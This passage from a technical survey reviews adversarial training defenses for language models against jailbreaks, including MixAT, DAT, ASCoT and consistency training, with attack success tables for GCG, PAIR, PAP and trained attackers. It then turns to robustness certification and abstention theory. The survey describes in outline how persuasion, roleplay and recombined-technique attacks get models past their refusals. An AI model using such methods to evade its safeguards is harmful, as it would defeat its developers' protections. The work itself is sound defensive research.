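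The training takes nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, but far fewer than R2D2, an earlier defense that generates GCG prompts during training. On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes and did better on only one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues could still break their trained Llama-3 model by hand. *Steering Beyond the Support* also avoids collecting attacks by simulating the activations that a successful attack would produce.

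### Combining written prompts with continuous changes

Perturbations leave a gap, because they start from plain requests and may not reach a fluent prompt with a very different wording. *MIXAT* (2025) fills part of it by moving the starting point. If R(x) is the set of persuasive rewritings of a request x, its adversary can use any input in

$$\left\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon \,\right\}$$

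where δ changes the word embeddings. The rewritings come from PAP, which draws on 40 persuasion strategies. About half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones, all with perturbations. The loss makes the harmful response less probable and a safe one more probable, and a further term preserves ordinary behavior.

PAP is the only written attack in the standard version of the training. The tests add five attacks held out of training, including PAIR, TAP and GCG. The tests use only 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. CAT is an earlier method that perturbs the embeddings of plain requests.

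| Llama-3-8B | PAP succeeds (%) | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT (model released by its developers) | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Rewritings without perturbations | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
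| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

Training on rewritings protects against other fluent prompts but not against GCG. CAT has the opposite effect, reducing GCG's success rate to 7.5% but leaving PAIR's unchanged. MixAT improves on both counts, and applying rewritings and perturbations to the same prompt matters. When a variant only alternated between them, at least one attack still succeeded on 37.5% of requests.

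GCG was the only held-out attack that succeeded against MixAT on more than 2.5% of requests. The others include PAIR and TAP, which, like PAP, write fluent prompts. MixAT did worse than CAT against GCG, which is less similar to PAP. Using GCG prompts for a tenth of the training mix cut GCG's success rate to 2.5%, below CAT's 7.5%, but raised the estimated training cost from about $8 to $64.

On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, training on rewritings alone left every request open to at least one attack, while MixAT reduced the share to 7.5%. MixAT also has to generate new adversarial inputs as the model changes during training. When the researchers generated them all in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, the share of requests open to at least one attack rose from 25% to 52.5%.

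The main drawback is needless refusal. MixAT's Llama model answered only 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 73.3 to 55.6, though its MMLU accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A general tendency to refuse doesn't explain all of its robustness, because CAT's model refused nearly as many harmless requests and was far easier to attack. Needless refusal was also less common on Zephyr-7B, which still answered 74% of the harmless requests after MixAT training. The training reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 15%.

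### Covering the prompts that real language contains

*Distributional adversarial training* (DAT), the method of Hu and colleagues, aims directly at the gap between the data set and real language. Most language models write from left to right, so they predict a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that comes before a given response. DAT uses one to generate many plausible prompts for each harmful response and minimizes

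$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{refusal}})\right] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here D_harm is a set of harmful responses and p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts. L_adv is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability and the harmful response a low one. L_KL penalizes changes in the model's behavior on ordinary prompts. The adversary perturbs the embeddings of each generated prompt, as MixAT does with its rewritten prompts. Hu and colleagues kept the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behavior, for a total of 1,600.

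A theorem supports the idea. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the diffusion model's distribution over prompts differs from the real one by at most ε on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then

$$\left|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where R_diff is the average loss over generated prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1. But nobody knows the real distribution, so nobody can measure ε directly. The theorem also concerns an average. A prompt that turns up once in a billion conversations barely affects the average, yet an adversary can use it every time.

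The next table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviors from a different collection than the training data.

| Llama-3-8B | GCG (%) | PAIR | BoN | Diffusion-generated prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
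| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

DAT more than halves the best earlier figure in the last column, but nearly all of that gain comes from diffusion-generated prompts, the kind it trained on. For DAT, that column therefore shows transfer to new requests rather than to a new attack type. MixAT is at least as good as DAT against the other attacks, which include plain requests sampled repeatedly. The success rates of those attacks add up to 10% against MixAT, so together they broke at most 10 of the 100 behaviors, while the rates against DAT add up to 18%. The results for Qwen2.5-14B follow the same pattern.

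The table better supports the claim that a gap exists. Diffusion-generated prompts defeated every earlier defense on at least 77% of behaviors, including defenses that almost completely stopped BoN. It is less clear whether DAT closes the gap for other natural prompts, because the main comparison includes no attack designed to produce the translations and simple rewordings that motivated the method.

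Hu and colleagues also found that raising the number of training prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks from 54% to 22%. Among models equally willing to answer harmless requests, those trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for those trained on the 16 least effective. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be likely under the real distribution. A simpler explanation is that the least effective prompts had failed even against the undefended model, so they gave it little to correct, much as random noise did for classifiers of handwritten digits.

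DAT lowered the model's XSTest score from 66% to 46%, which is also CAT's score. These scores are not comparable with MixAT's, because the MixAT paper reports 98% for the same undefended model. The two papers' PAIR attacks also differ in strength, with success rates of 30% and 67.5% on that model.

### Training on recombinations of known techniques

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, suggest that developers can anticipate new attacks because most recombine older techniques. They analyzed 32 papers on attacks from a two-year period. They used an automated pipeline to extract the "skills" each attack relies on and merge similar ones into a small dictionary of basic skills, each described by language models.

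Dictionary learning usually represents each item as a list of numbers v and looks for basic entries d₁, d₂, … that can rebuild every item from only a few entries at a time:

$$v \approx \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

For example, a new attack might be 0.7 times "fictional setting" plus 0.5 times "appeal to authority", plus a remainder. If the remainder is small, the attack contains little that the dictionary lacks. Dabas and colleagues tried to rebuild unseen attacks from the skills in earlier ones. They report that a few skills explain these attacks well, and that the explanation keeps improving as the dictionary covers more skills.

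Dabas and colleagues' method, ASCoT, trains models on varied combinations of skills instead of separate attacks. They report that it substantially improves robustness to unseen attacks, including attacks that span several turns, while keeping needless refusals low. They also found that covering more skills matters more than adding data.

The improving fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding entries to a dictionary can never make its best reconstruction worse, so the fit would improve even if new attacks had nothing special in common with old ones. A useful control would be a dictionary of the same size built from ordinary writing techniques. If it reconstructed later attacks equally well, the first dictionary would contain little that is specific to attacks.

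The hypothesis would be wrong if the dictionary regularly failed to explain large parts of successful new attacks and had to keep growing to cover them. A few truly new attacks would not refute it, since it only says that new attacks are *largely* recombinations. The case for the training method could fail separately. If an ASCoT model resisted attacks that the dictionary explains poorly as well as those it explains well, recombination would not be the reason for its robustness. If the model often failed against new combinations of skills it had trained on, covering the skills would not be enough.

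*CHASE* (2026) reports a related result without using a dictionary. It trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with no templates to copy, and trains the defender on the attacks this produces. This gave broader robustness than training on fixed templates. The paper attributes the improvement to the attacker converging on a few basic ways of framing a request that are also dominant in published attacks, which fits the recombination hypothesis. The defender's needless refusals cluster in fiction, roleplay and games, which are also common settings for attacks. Training on a widely used technique can therefore make a model refuse people who use it innocently.

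### Answering as if the request were plain

Consistency training, which developers also use against misleading cues, needs no separately written refusals. A model that refuses a plain request but complies with an adversarial version of it can learn from its own refusal. Irpan and colleagues collected 830 to 1,330 such pairs for each model, using roleplay, added text and harmful requests hidden in long lists. They applied bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to these refusals and compared it with activation consistency training (ACT), which minimizes

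$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{adversarial}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\rVert^2\right]$$

where h is the activation at word t and layer l, and θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before training. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. The BCT model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model. Training with both losses gave about the same result as BCT alone. The tests mix attacks seen in training with unseen ones, so the 5.7% is not a measure of transfer.

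As with misleading cues, ACT is weaker when the adversarial text comes last, because it trains the model only on the words that follow the added text. Irpan and colleagues restricted it this way because training on all positions was unstable. They report that ACT still made attacks at the end of a prompt less successful, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on suggested answers placed there.

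Later work on reasoning models ranked the two methods differently. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested them with fixed templates and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model. Both tests used new harmful requests.

| Attack success (%) | Fixed: no defense | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Trained attacker: no defense | Trained attacker: ACT | Trained attacker: BCT |
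|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |

ACT is clearly better on the two Qwen models. But against the smallest model after BCT, the trained attacker did worse than the fixed templates (36% compared with 51%). An adversary could have used the templates too, so the trained attacker did not find the worst prompts available, and its other figures may also be too low.

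BCT has another limitation, which is that its target responses never change. If the model starts to give a new kind of bad answer during training, nothing in the data addresses it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own response to the adversarial prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each word y_t:

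$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{adversarial}}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{plain}})$$

If the model gives a word a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, their log probabilities differ by log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes that word less likely. The next table shows how often a trained attacker succeeded and how the models scored on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. OPCT stands for on-policy consistency training.

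| Model | Attack succeeds: no defense (%) | Attack: BCT | Attack: OPCT | GPQA: no defense | GPQA: BCT | GPQA: OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |

Han and colleagues give lower figures for BCT elsewhere in the same paper, 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models, but OPCT does better by either set of figures. The 0% for BCT on GPT-OSS 20B means little, because the training had broken the model and left it unable to give useful help with anything. It scored 3.5% on four-option questions, far below what guessing would give.

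OPCT's side effects were too large to call "minimal". Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on a math test, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on a test of following instructions. BCT's larger losses may be due to its learning rate, which was ten times higher than OPCT's on all three models.

The result also covers only one type of attack. The training prompts and the trained attacker's starting examples all use roleplay or invented scenarios. OPCT transfers well to new requests and to new prompts of a similar kind, but the experiment does not show whether it transfers to an attack like GCG.

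None of these methods teaches a model to refuse a request it already answers when asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they removed examples where the plain response was bad. Imran and colleagues cite 2026 work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened problems a model already had.

### Variety, abstraction or closeness to the test

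The largest gains in these experiments are on attacks that resemble the training data. DAT is strongest against diffusion-generated prompts, MixAT against fluent rewritings, and the version of MixAT trained with GCG prompts against GCG. When a new method beats older ones on a mixed set of attacks, much of its lead can come from the one attack that resembles its training data.

Perturbing embeddings or activations during training nevertheless protects models against some attacks they weren't trained on. When Hu and colleagues added perturbations to training on diffusion-generated prompts, BoN's success rate fell from 88% to 0% and GCG's from 20% to 8%, although neither attack was in the training data. Perturbations help less against fluent prompts with very different wording. LAT stopped BoN completely, but 94% of the diffusion-generated attacks still succeeded against it. Perturbations and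 written prompts protect against different attacks, which is probably why methods that combine them do best.

The evidence for training on more varied prompts is mixed. More prompts per behavior helped DAT, but only against the kind of prompt it trained on. MixAT's 40 persuasion strategies gave no protection against GCG until the researchers added perturbations. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* makes the strongest case for variety, but in techniques rather than examples.

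*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense that learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust and by how much, is a counterexample. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone, 96.6% after training on plain requests, human-written attacks and GCG prompts together, and 98.3% after training on only the human-written attacks. Needless refusals stayed between 10% and 11.5% throughout. Different attacks may weaken the same internal signal that triggers refusal, in which case strengthening that signal would help against all of them, whatever the training examples were. But one attack could still succeed often despite an average near 97%, so more varied training might still help against an adversary who picks the best attack.

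## What can be proved about attacks not seen in training

Experiments are limited to attacks that somebody has already thought of, but a proof can also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, though only if it rests on some assumption about them.

Suppose two labeling rules agree on every image in the training data but disagree on some other image. Both rules produce the same training data, so the learner ends up with the same classifier either way, and that classifier mislabels the other image under one of the rules. An adversary allowed to turn any input into any other can always present that image. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by imitating an expert, similarly concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee against arbitrary changes requires either structural assumptions or a system that abstains on some inputs.

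A theorem about unseen attacks has to assume that the attack is limited, that the learner has some information about it, or that the model can decline to answer. Limiting the attack may not be enough on its own, because in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data, a model cannot resist two kinds of small perturbation at once.

### A proven radius around each image

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier f into a new classifier g with a provable guarantee. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and f gives the most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then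 g gives the same answer for every change δ with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Such a variable falls below 2.33 with probability of about 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give a radius of about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits what is known about f, namely that it gives the right answer on 99% of the noisy copies of the original image. Changing the image shifts all of these copies by the same amount. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with 1% of the original copies beyond it. After a change of size r, it is still right on a share Φ(2.33 − r/σ) of the copies. With σ = 0.5, that share is about 91% for a change of 0.5 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where another answer could win. The proof doesn't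 depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

Within the radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, and gradient masking cannot produce a false guarantee. The main weakness is that nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong and limits how large the radius can be. If f gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993. The radius is then 1.23, even if f would give that answer on every possible noisy copy.

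The table shows their results on ImageNet. The second column is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Correct with guarantee (%) | Correct without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

An ℓ2 radius also gives some protection in other norms. Changing each of an image's n numbers by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of ε√n. For a 32 by 32 color image, √n is about 55, so a radius of 1.16 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 5.4 brightness steps out of 255. This is useful, though smaller than the 8 steps researchers commonly use in training. For a 224 by 224 image, √n is about 388 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.8 steps, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognizable under more noise,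 so a developer can recover some of this loss by raising σ.

The same radius covers practically no rotation. If a 224 by 224 picture is black on the left half and white on the right, turning it by one degree changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 23, which is twenty times the radius. The guarantee covers a turn of only about 0.04 degrees. It would cover a somewhat larger turn for a picture with softer edges, but not one large enough to matter.

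A second theorem shows that this region can't be enlarged from p alone, because for any change outside the radius, some classifier with the same value of p would give a different answer. A real classifier may well resist that change, but proving it requires knowing more about the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how researchers have also changed the noise to certify regions of other shapes, though the developer still has to choose the shape before the attack arrives.

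### From a trained attack to a wider one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied how much worse a model can do when the adversary has more options than in training. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x used in training, and T(x) a larger set that contains all of S(x). They split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g, and define the *variation* of h over a set N as

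$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

This is the greatest distance between the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma_g\,V(h,T)$$

where ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and σ_g limits how fast that output changes with the features. An attack that barely moves the features can barely raise the loss.

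A developer who doesn't know T cannot measure V(h,T), but V(h,S) can bound it if the two attacks are linked by what Dai and colleagues call an *expansion function*. This is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor that training could produce. If it exists, training that makes the features steadier under the known attack also lowers the bound for the unknown one. Ordinary training gives no such bound because S contains only the unaltered image, so V(h,S) is always zero and no expansion function exists, except in trivial cases.

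For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between ℓp attacks. Suppose a linear extractor for CIFAR10 images is trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and the new attack is ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255. This noise has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so it can move the features at most 3.5 times as far, and s(v) = 3.5v works. But an expansion function is useful only if it grows slowly. Any two CIFAR10 images are at most 55 apart in ℓ2 norm, so s(v) = 55v works even for an adversary who can replace the image with any other.

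Even a slowly growing expansion function can give a weak bound. Take the model's class scores as the features and suppose that the variation in training is 0.5. The usual loss can change at most √2 times as fast as the scores, so with s(v) = 3.5v the bound allows the loss to rise by about 2.5, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 for a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and that they do not know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They measured 315 saved networks for each trained attack, and a line with a fairly small slope covered the variation under wider ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. This is encouraging, but the same line might not cover other networks.

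They also added variation to the training loss as a penalty, much like the one in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The next table gives results for one network on CIFAR10. In the last two columns, the adversary can also use the attack used in training.

| Training | No attack (%) | Trained attack | Trained or spatial attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
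| ℓ2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty helps against attacks absent from training but lowers ordinary accuracy. The bound suggests why, since it limits only the *increase* in loss. A model that gives every picture the same scores has no variation and no increase, but it is useless.

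### What access to an attacker buys

A learner can get information from an attacker instead of assuming that the new attack resembles a known one. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) make no assumption about which changes the attacker may use and study how much different kinds of access to the attacker help.

The results depend on two measures of how rich a set of classifiers is. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest group of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. It determines how many random examples a learner needs. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing examples one at a time and revealing the right label after each guess.

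Suppose each classifier labels a number positive if it lies above some cutoff. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the VC dimension is 1. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining cutoffs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes, which is the Littlestone dimension. If the cutoff can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but an adversary can force mistakes forever.

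The most helpful attacker is a *perfect attack oracle*, which takes a classifier and an image and either finds an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The learner goes through its training images repeatedly, correcting its classifier after each successful attack, until no attack succeeds in a full pass. If some classifier in the set the learner chooses from resists all the allowed changes, a suitable learner needs no more corrections than the Littlestone dimension of that set. With enough training images, the final classifier also resists the attacks on new images. If a developer has a perfect oracle for each of several attack types, calling them in turn gives a perfect oracle for the union of those types.

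Real attacks such as PGD are imperfect, and with an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee resistance only to that attacker. Their method keeps correcting the classifier until one version withstands enough attacks in a row. If the Littlestone dimension is 20, a version that withstands 150 in a row will, with 99% confidence, be fooled by fewer than 5% of future attacks by the same attacker. A stronger search within the same limits could still fool it every time, much as the Boundary Attack defeated the threshold filters on MNIST.

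A developer can also keep correcting the model after release. If the learner sees every successful attack and its correct label, the total number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, even if the adversary keeps inventing new attack types. This is the strongest guarantee in the paper, but this limit can be enormous. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 160 million classifiers, and the base-2 logarithm of that count gives a limit of 160 million successful attacks.

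More ordinary data cannot replace this access, because unaltered inputs contain no information about the attack. Montasser and colleagues prove that, for a set of a million cutoffs, the adversary can succeed about 10 times against any learner, even one that knows the exact distribution of unaltered inputs.

### How far the new inputs are from the old ones

A developer with no attacker to query may still have some unlabeled inputs of the new kind. Research on *domain adaptation* bounds a model's error on such inputs by its error on the training distribution plus a distance between the two distributions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives this version of a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2006 and 2010), which holds with high probability:

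$$R_{\text{new}}(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h} R_{\text{train}}(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f_{\text{train}} - f_{\text{new}}\rvert + d_{TV}(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

R is the error rate, ĥ is the trained classifier, d is the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. The third term measures how often the right labels differ between the two settings, and the last is the total variation distance.

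Suppose the best classifier has a 2% error rate, the second term is 1% and the right labels stay the same. With a distance of 0.05, the error on the new inputs is at most 8%. If the new inputs never occur in the training distribution, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is 103%, which any classifier satisfies. Adversarial changes can easily make the distance this large. If every pixel in a collection of scans is pure black or pure white, brightening one black pixel by a single step gives an image that could not have come from the collection. Nobody could see that change, but applying it to every scan makes the distance 1.

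The 2010 work also has a finer measure, based only on how often two classifiers from the chosen set disagree on each distribution. It ignores many irrelevant differences but can still reach its maximum. Suppose the classifiers are cutoffs, the training numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the new ones lie between 1 and 2. Cutoffs at 1 and 2 agree on all the training numbers and disagree on all the new ones, so the distance is 1, the maximum. If the true cutoff is 0.5, the learner can find it approximately and label every new number correctly. If it is 1.5, the training data shows only that the cutoff is not below 1, and the learner has to guess. The bound guarantees nothing useful in either case, so the lack of a useful guarantee is not evidence that the model will fail.

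Such distances are also hard to compute. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this takes exponential time in general, even for *halfspaces*, which are classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary.

### Declining some of the inputs

A model that may decline to answer can have a guarantee that holds for arbitrary inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss signs of COVID-19. No limit on pixel changes describes how the new scans differ from the old ones, but the system could flag the new ones as unfamiliar.

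The learner has to see the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which ones to answer. Otherwise an adversary can find one input that the model gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the whole batch reveals that something is odd. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled data.
2. Look for another classifier in the same set that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
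3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2, ignoring inputs already rejected. If there is none, stop and use h on the rest.

The proof assumes that the set contains the true labeling rule and that h makes no errors on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source.

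With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, both the error rate on the test inputs and the rejection rate on unaltered inputs are, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε* is 5.9%, even if the adversary knows the classifier and the algorithm. For a VC dimension d of a million, reducing ε* to 10% would take about 7 billion training examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some sets of classifiers, no algorithm can improve on the dependence on d/n by more than logarithmic factors.

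The 5.9% counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones. If the model rejects 90% of a batch, errors on 5.9% of the batch could be 59% of the answers it gives. The rejection guarantee also protects only unaltered inputs. For an altered distribution Q and an ordinary distribution P,

$$\text{rejected}(Q) \;\le\; \text{rejected}(P) + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the two distributions don't overlap, the distance between them is 1 and the model may reject every altered input, so an adversary who can't cause many errors can still cause many rejections.

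Noise weakens the guarantee. If the best available rule can be wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on lower-case letters and tested them on two batches of images. Half the images in the first batch were capitals, and half in the second were near-copies of letters that the classifier had misread. They trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and the system rejected any image that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, the system made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the batch with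 capitals but failed on the one with near-copies.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A system that has to answer immediately cannot wait for a batch of test inputs. Recent work considers a stream in which some inputs are clean, meaning they come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary chooses the others. The learner doesn't know which are which. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but declining to answer counts as one only if the input was clean.

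*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs. Over T inputs, it makes at most d·log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes and, on average, declines at most two clean inputs. For d = 10 and a million inputs, the limit is about 480 mistakes.

Without that knowledge, the learner has to accept many more mistakes or needless refusals. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension. Both numbers grow roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of inputs. They also proved that, even with a VC dimension of 1, some adversary forces every learner to expect at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 needless refusals over a million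 inputs. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap between the two results by showing that the best possible bound on both numbers grows as √(dT), where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 3,200 of each, ignoring constant factors.

This last result assumes that the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. For an adversary who reacts to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues have a guarantee only for sets of classifiers with additional structure, such as linear ones. Their bound on the number of mistakes includes the term p⁵(log T)⁵, where p is the number of input features and T is the number of inputs. For two features and a million inputs, that term alone is about 16 million before constant factors, so the guarantee is meaningful only for far longer streams.

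When inputs arrive in a stream, the learner doesn't need to see test inputs in advance, but it must receive the correct label after each answer. The adversary's inputs must also follow the same labeling rule as the clean ones. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, extends some of the theory to labels that are wrong at random.

### The cost of deciding what to decline

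Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on a given set of examples, which can be intractable even for simple sets of classifiers. Klivans and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole batch and choosing which inputs to reject are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in computing time. For halfspaces, both are at least as hard as a long-standing problem in learning logical formulas that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

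There are two ways around this. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that works if, before seeing the test set, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a well-behaved training distribution, such as one in which every string of bits is equally likely, but allows any test distribution. Its algorithm compares averages of simple polynomials over the training and test inputs and removes test inputs that make the averages too large. It is much faster than earlier methods for several sets of classifiers, but photographs and conversations do not follow such well-behaved distributions.

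### Where open-ended language breaks the assumptions

Limits on an attack are hard to define for text. Adding "not" barely changes a question but can reverse the right answer, while translating the question changes every word and leaves the right answer the same. A developer could add noise to the word embeddings and prove that the model's answer won't change within a certain distance of the original question's embeddings, but the translation may be much farther away than that.

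A developer can prove whether a model resists a short list of changes by testing all of them. If a cue has 64 possible wordings and four possible positions, running the model on all 256 prompts shows whether any of them changes its answer to one question, provided the model always responds to the same prompt in the same way. The proof does not cover a 65th wording. Checking every prompt also quickly becomes impossible. If an adversary may replace each of 20 words with any of 10 synonyms, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ versions to check.

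The theorems about attackers and abstention need a fixed labeling rule, but many questions to a language model have no single right answer, or have one that changes over time. A developer could apply the theorems to a narrower question, such as whether the model should refuse a request. But people disagree about borderline requests. If the best available rule conflicts with the labels on 8% of requests, the limit for noisy labels implies that no algorithm can guarantee keeping both errors and needless rejections below 10%.

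A chatbot also cannot collect a large batch of messages before answering, and it rarely learns afterward whether its answer was right. Users' messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, and users' interests change, so even honest messages are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. A perfect attack oracle would have to find a harmful prompt or prove that none exists among all possible texts.

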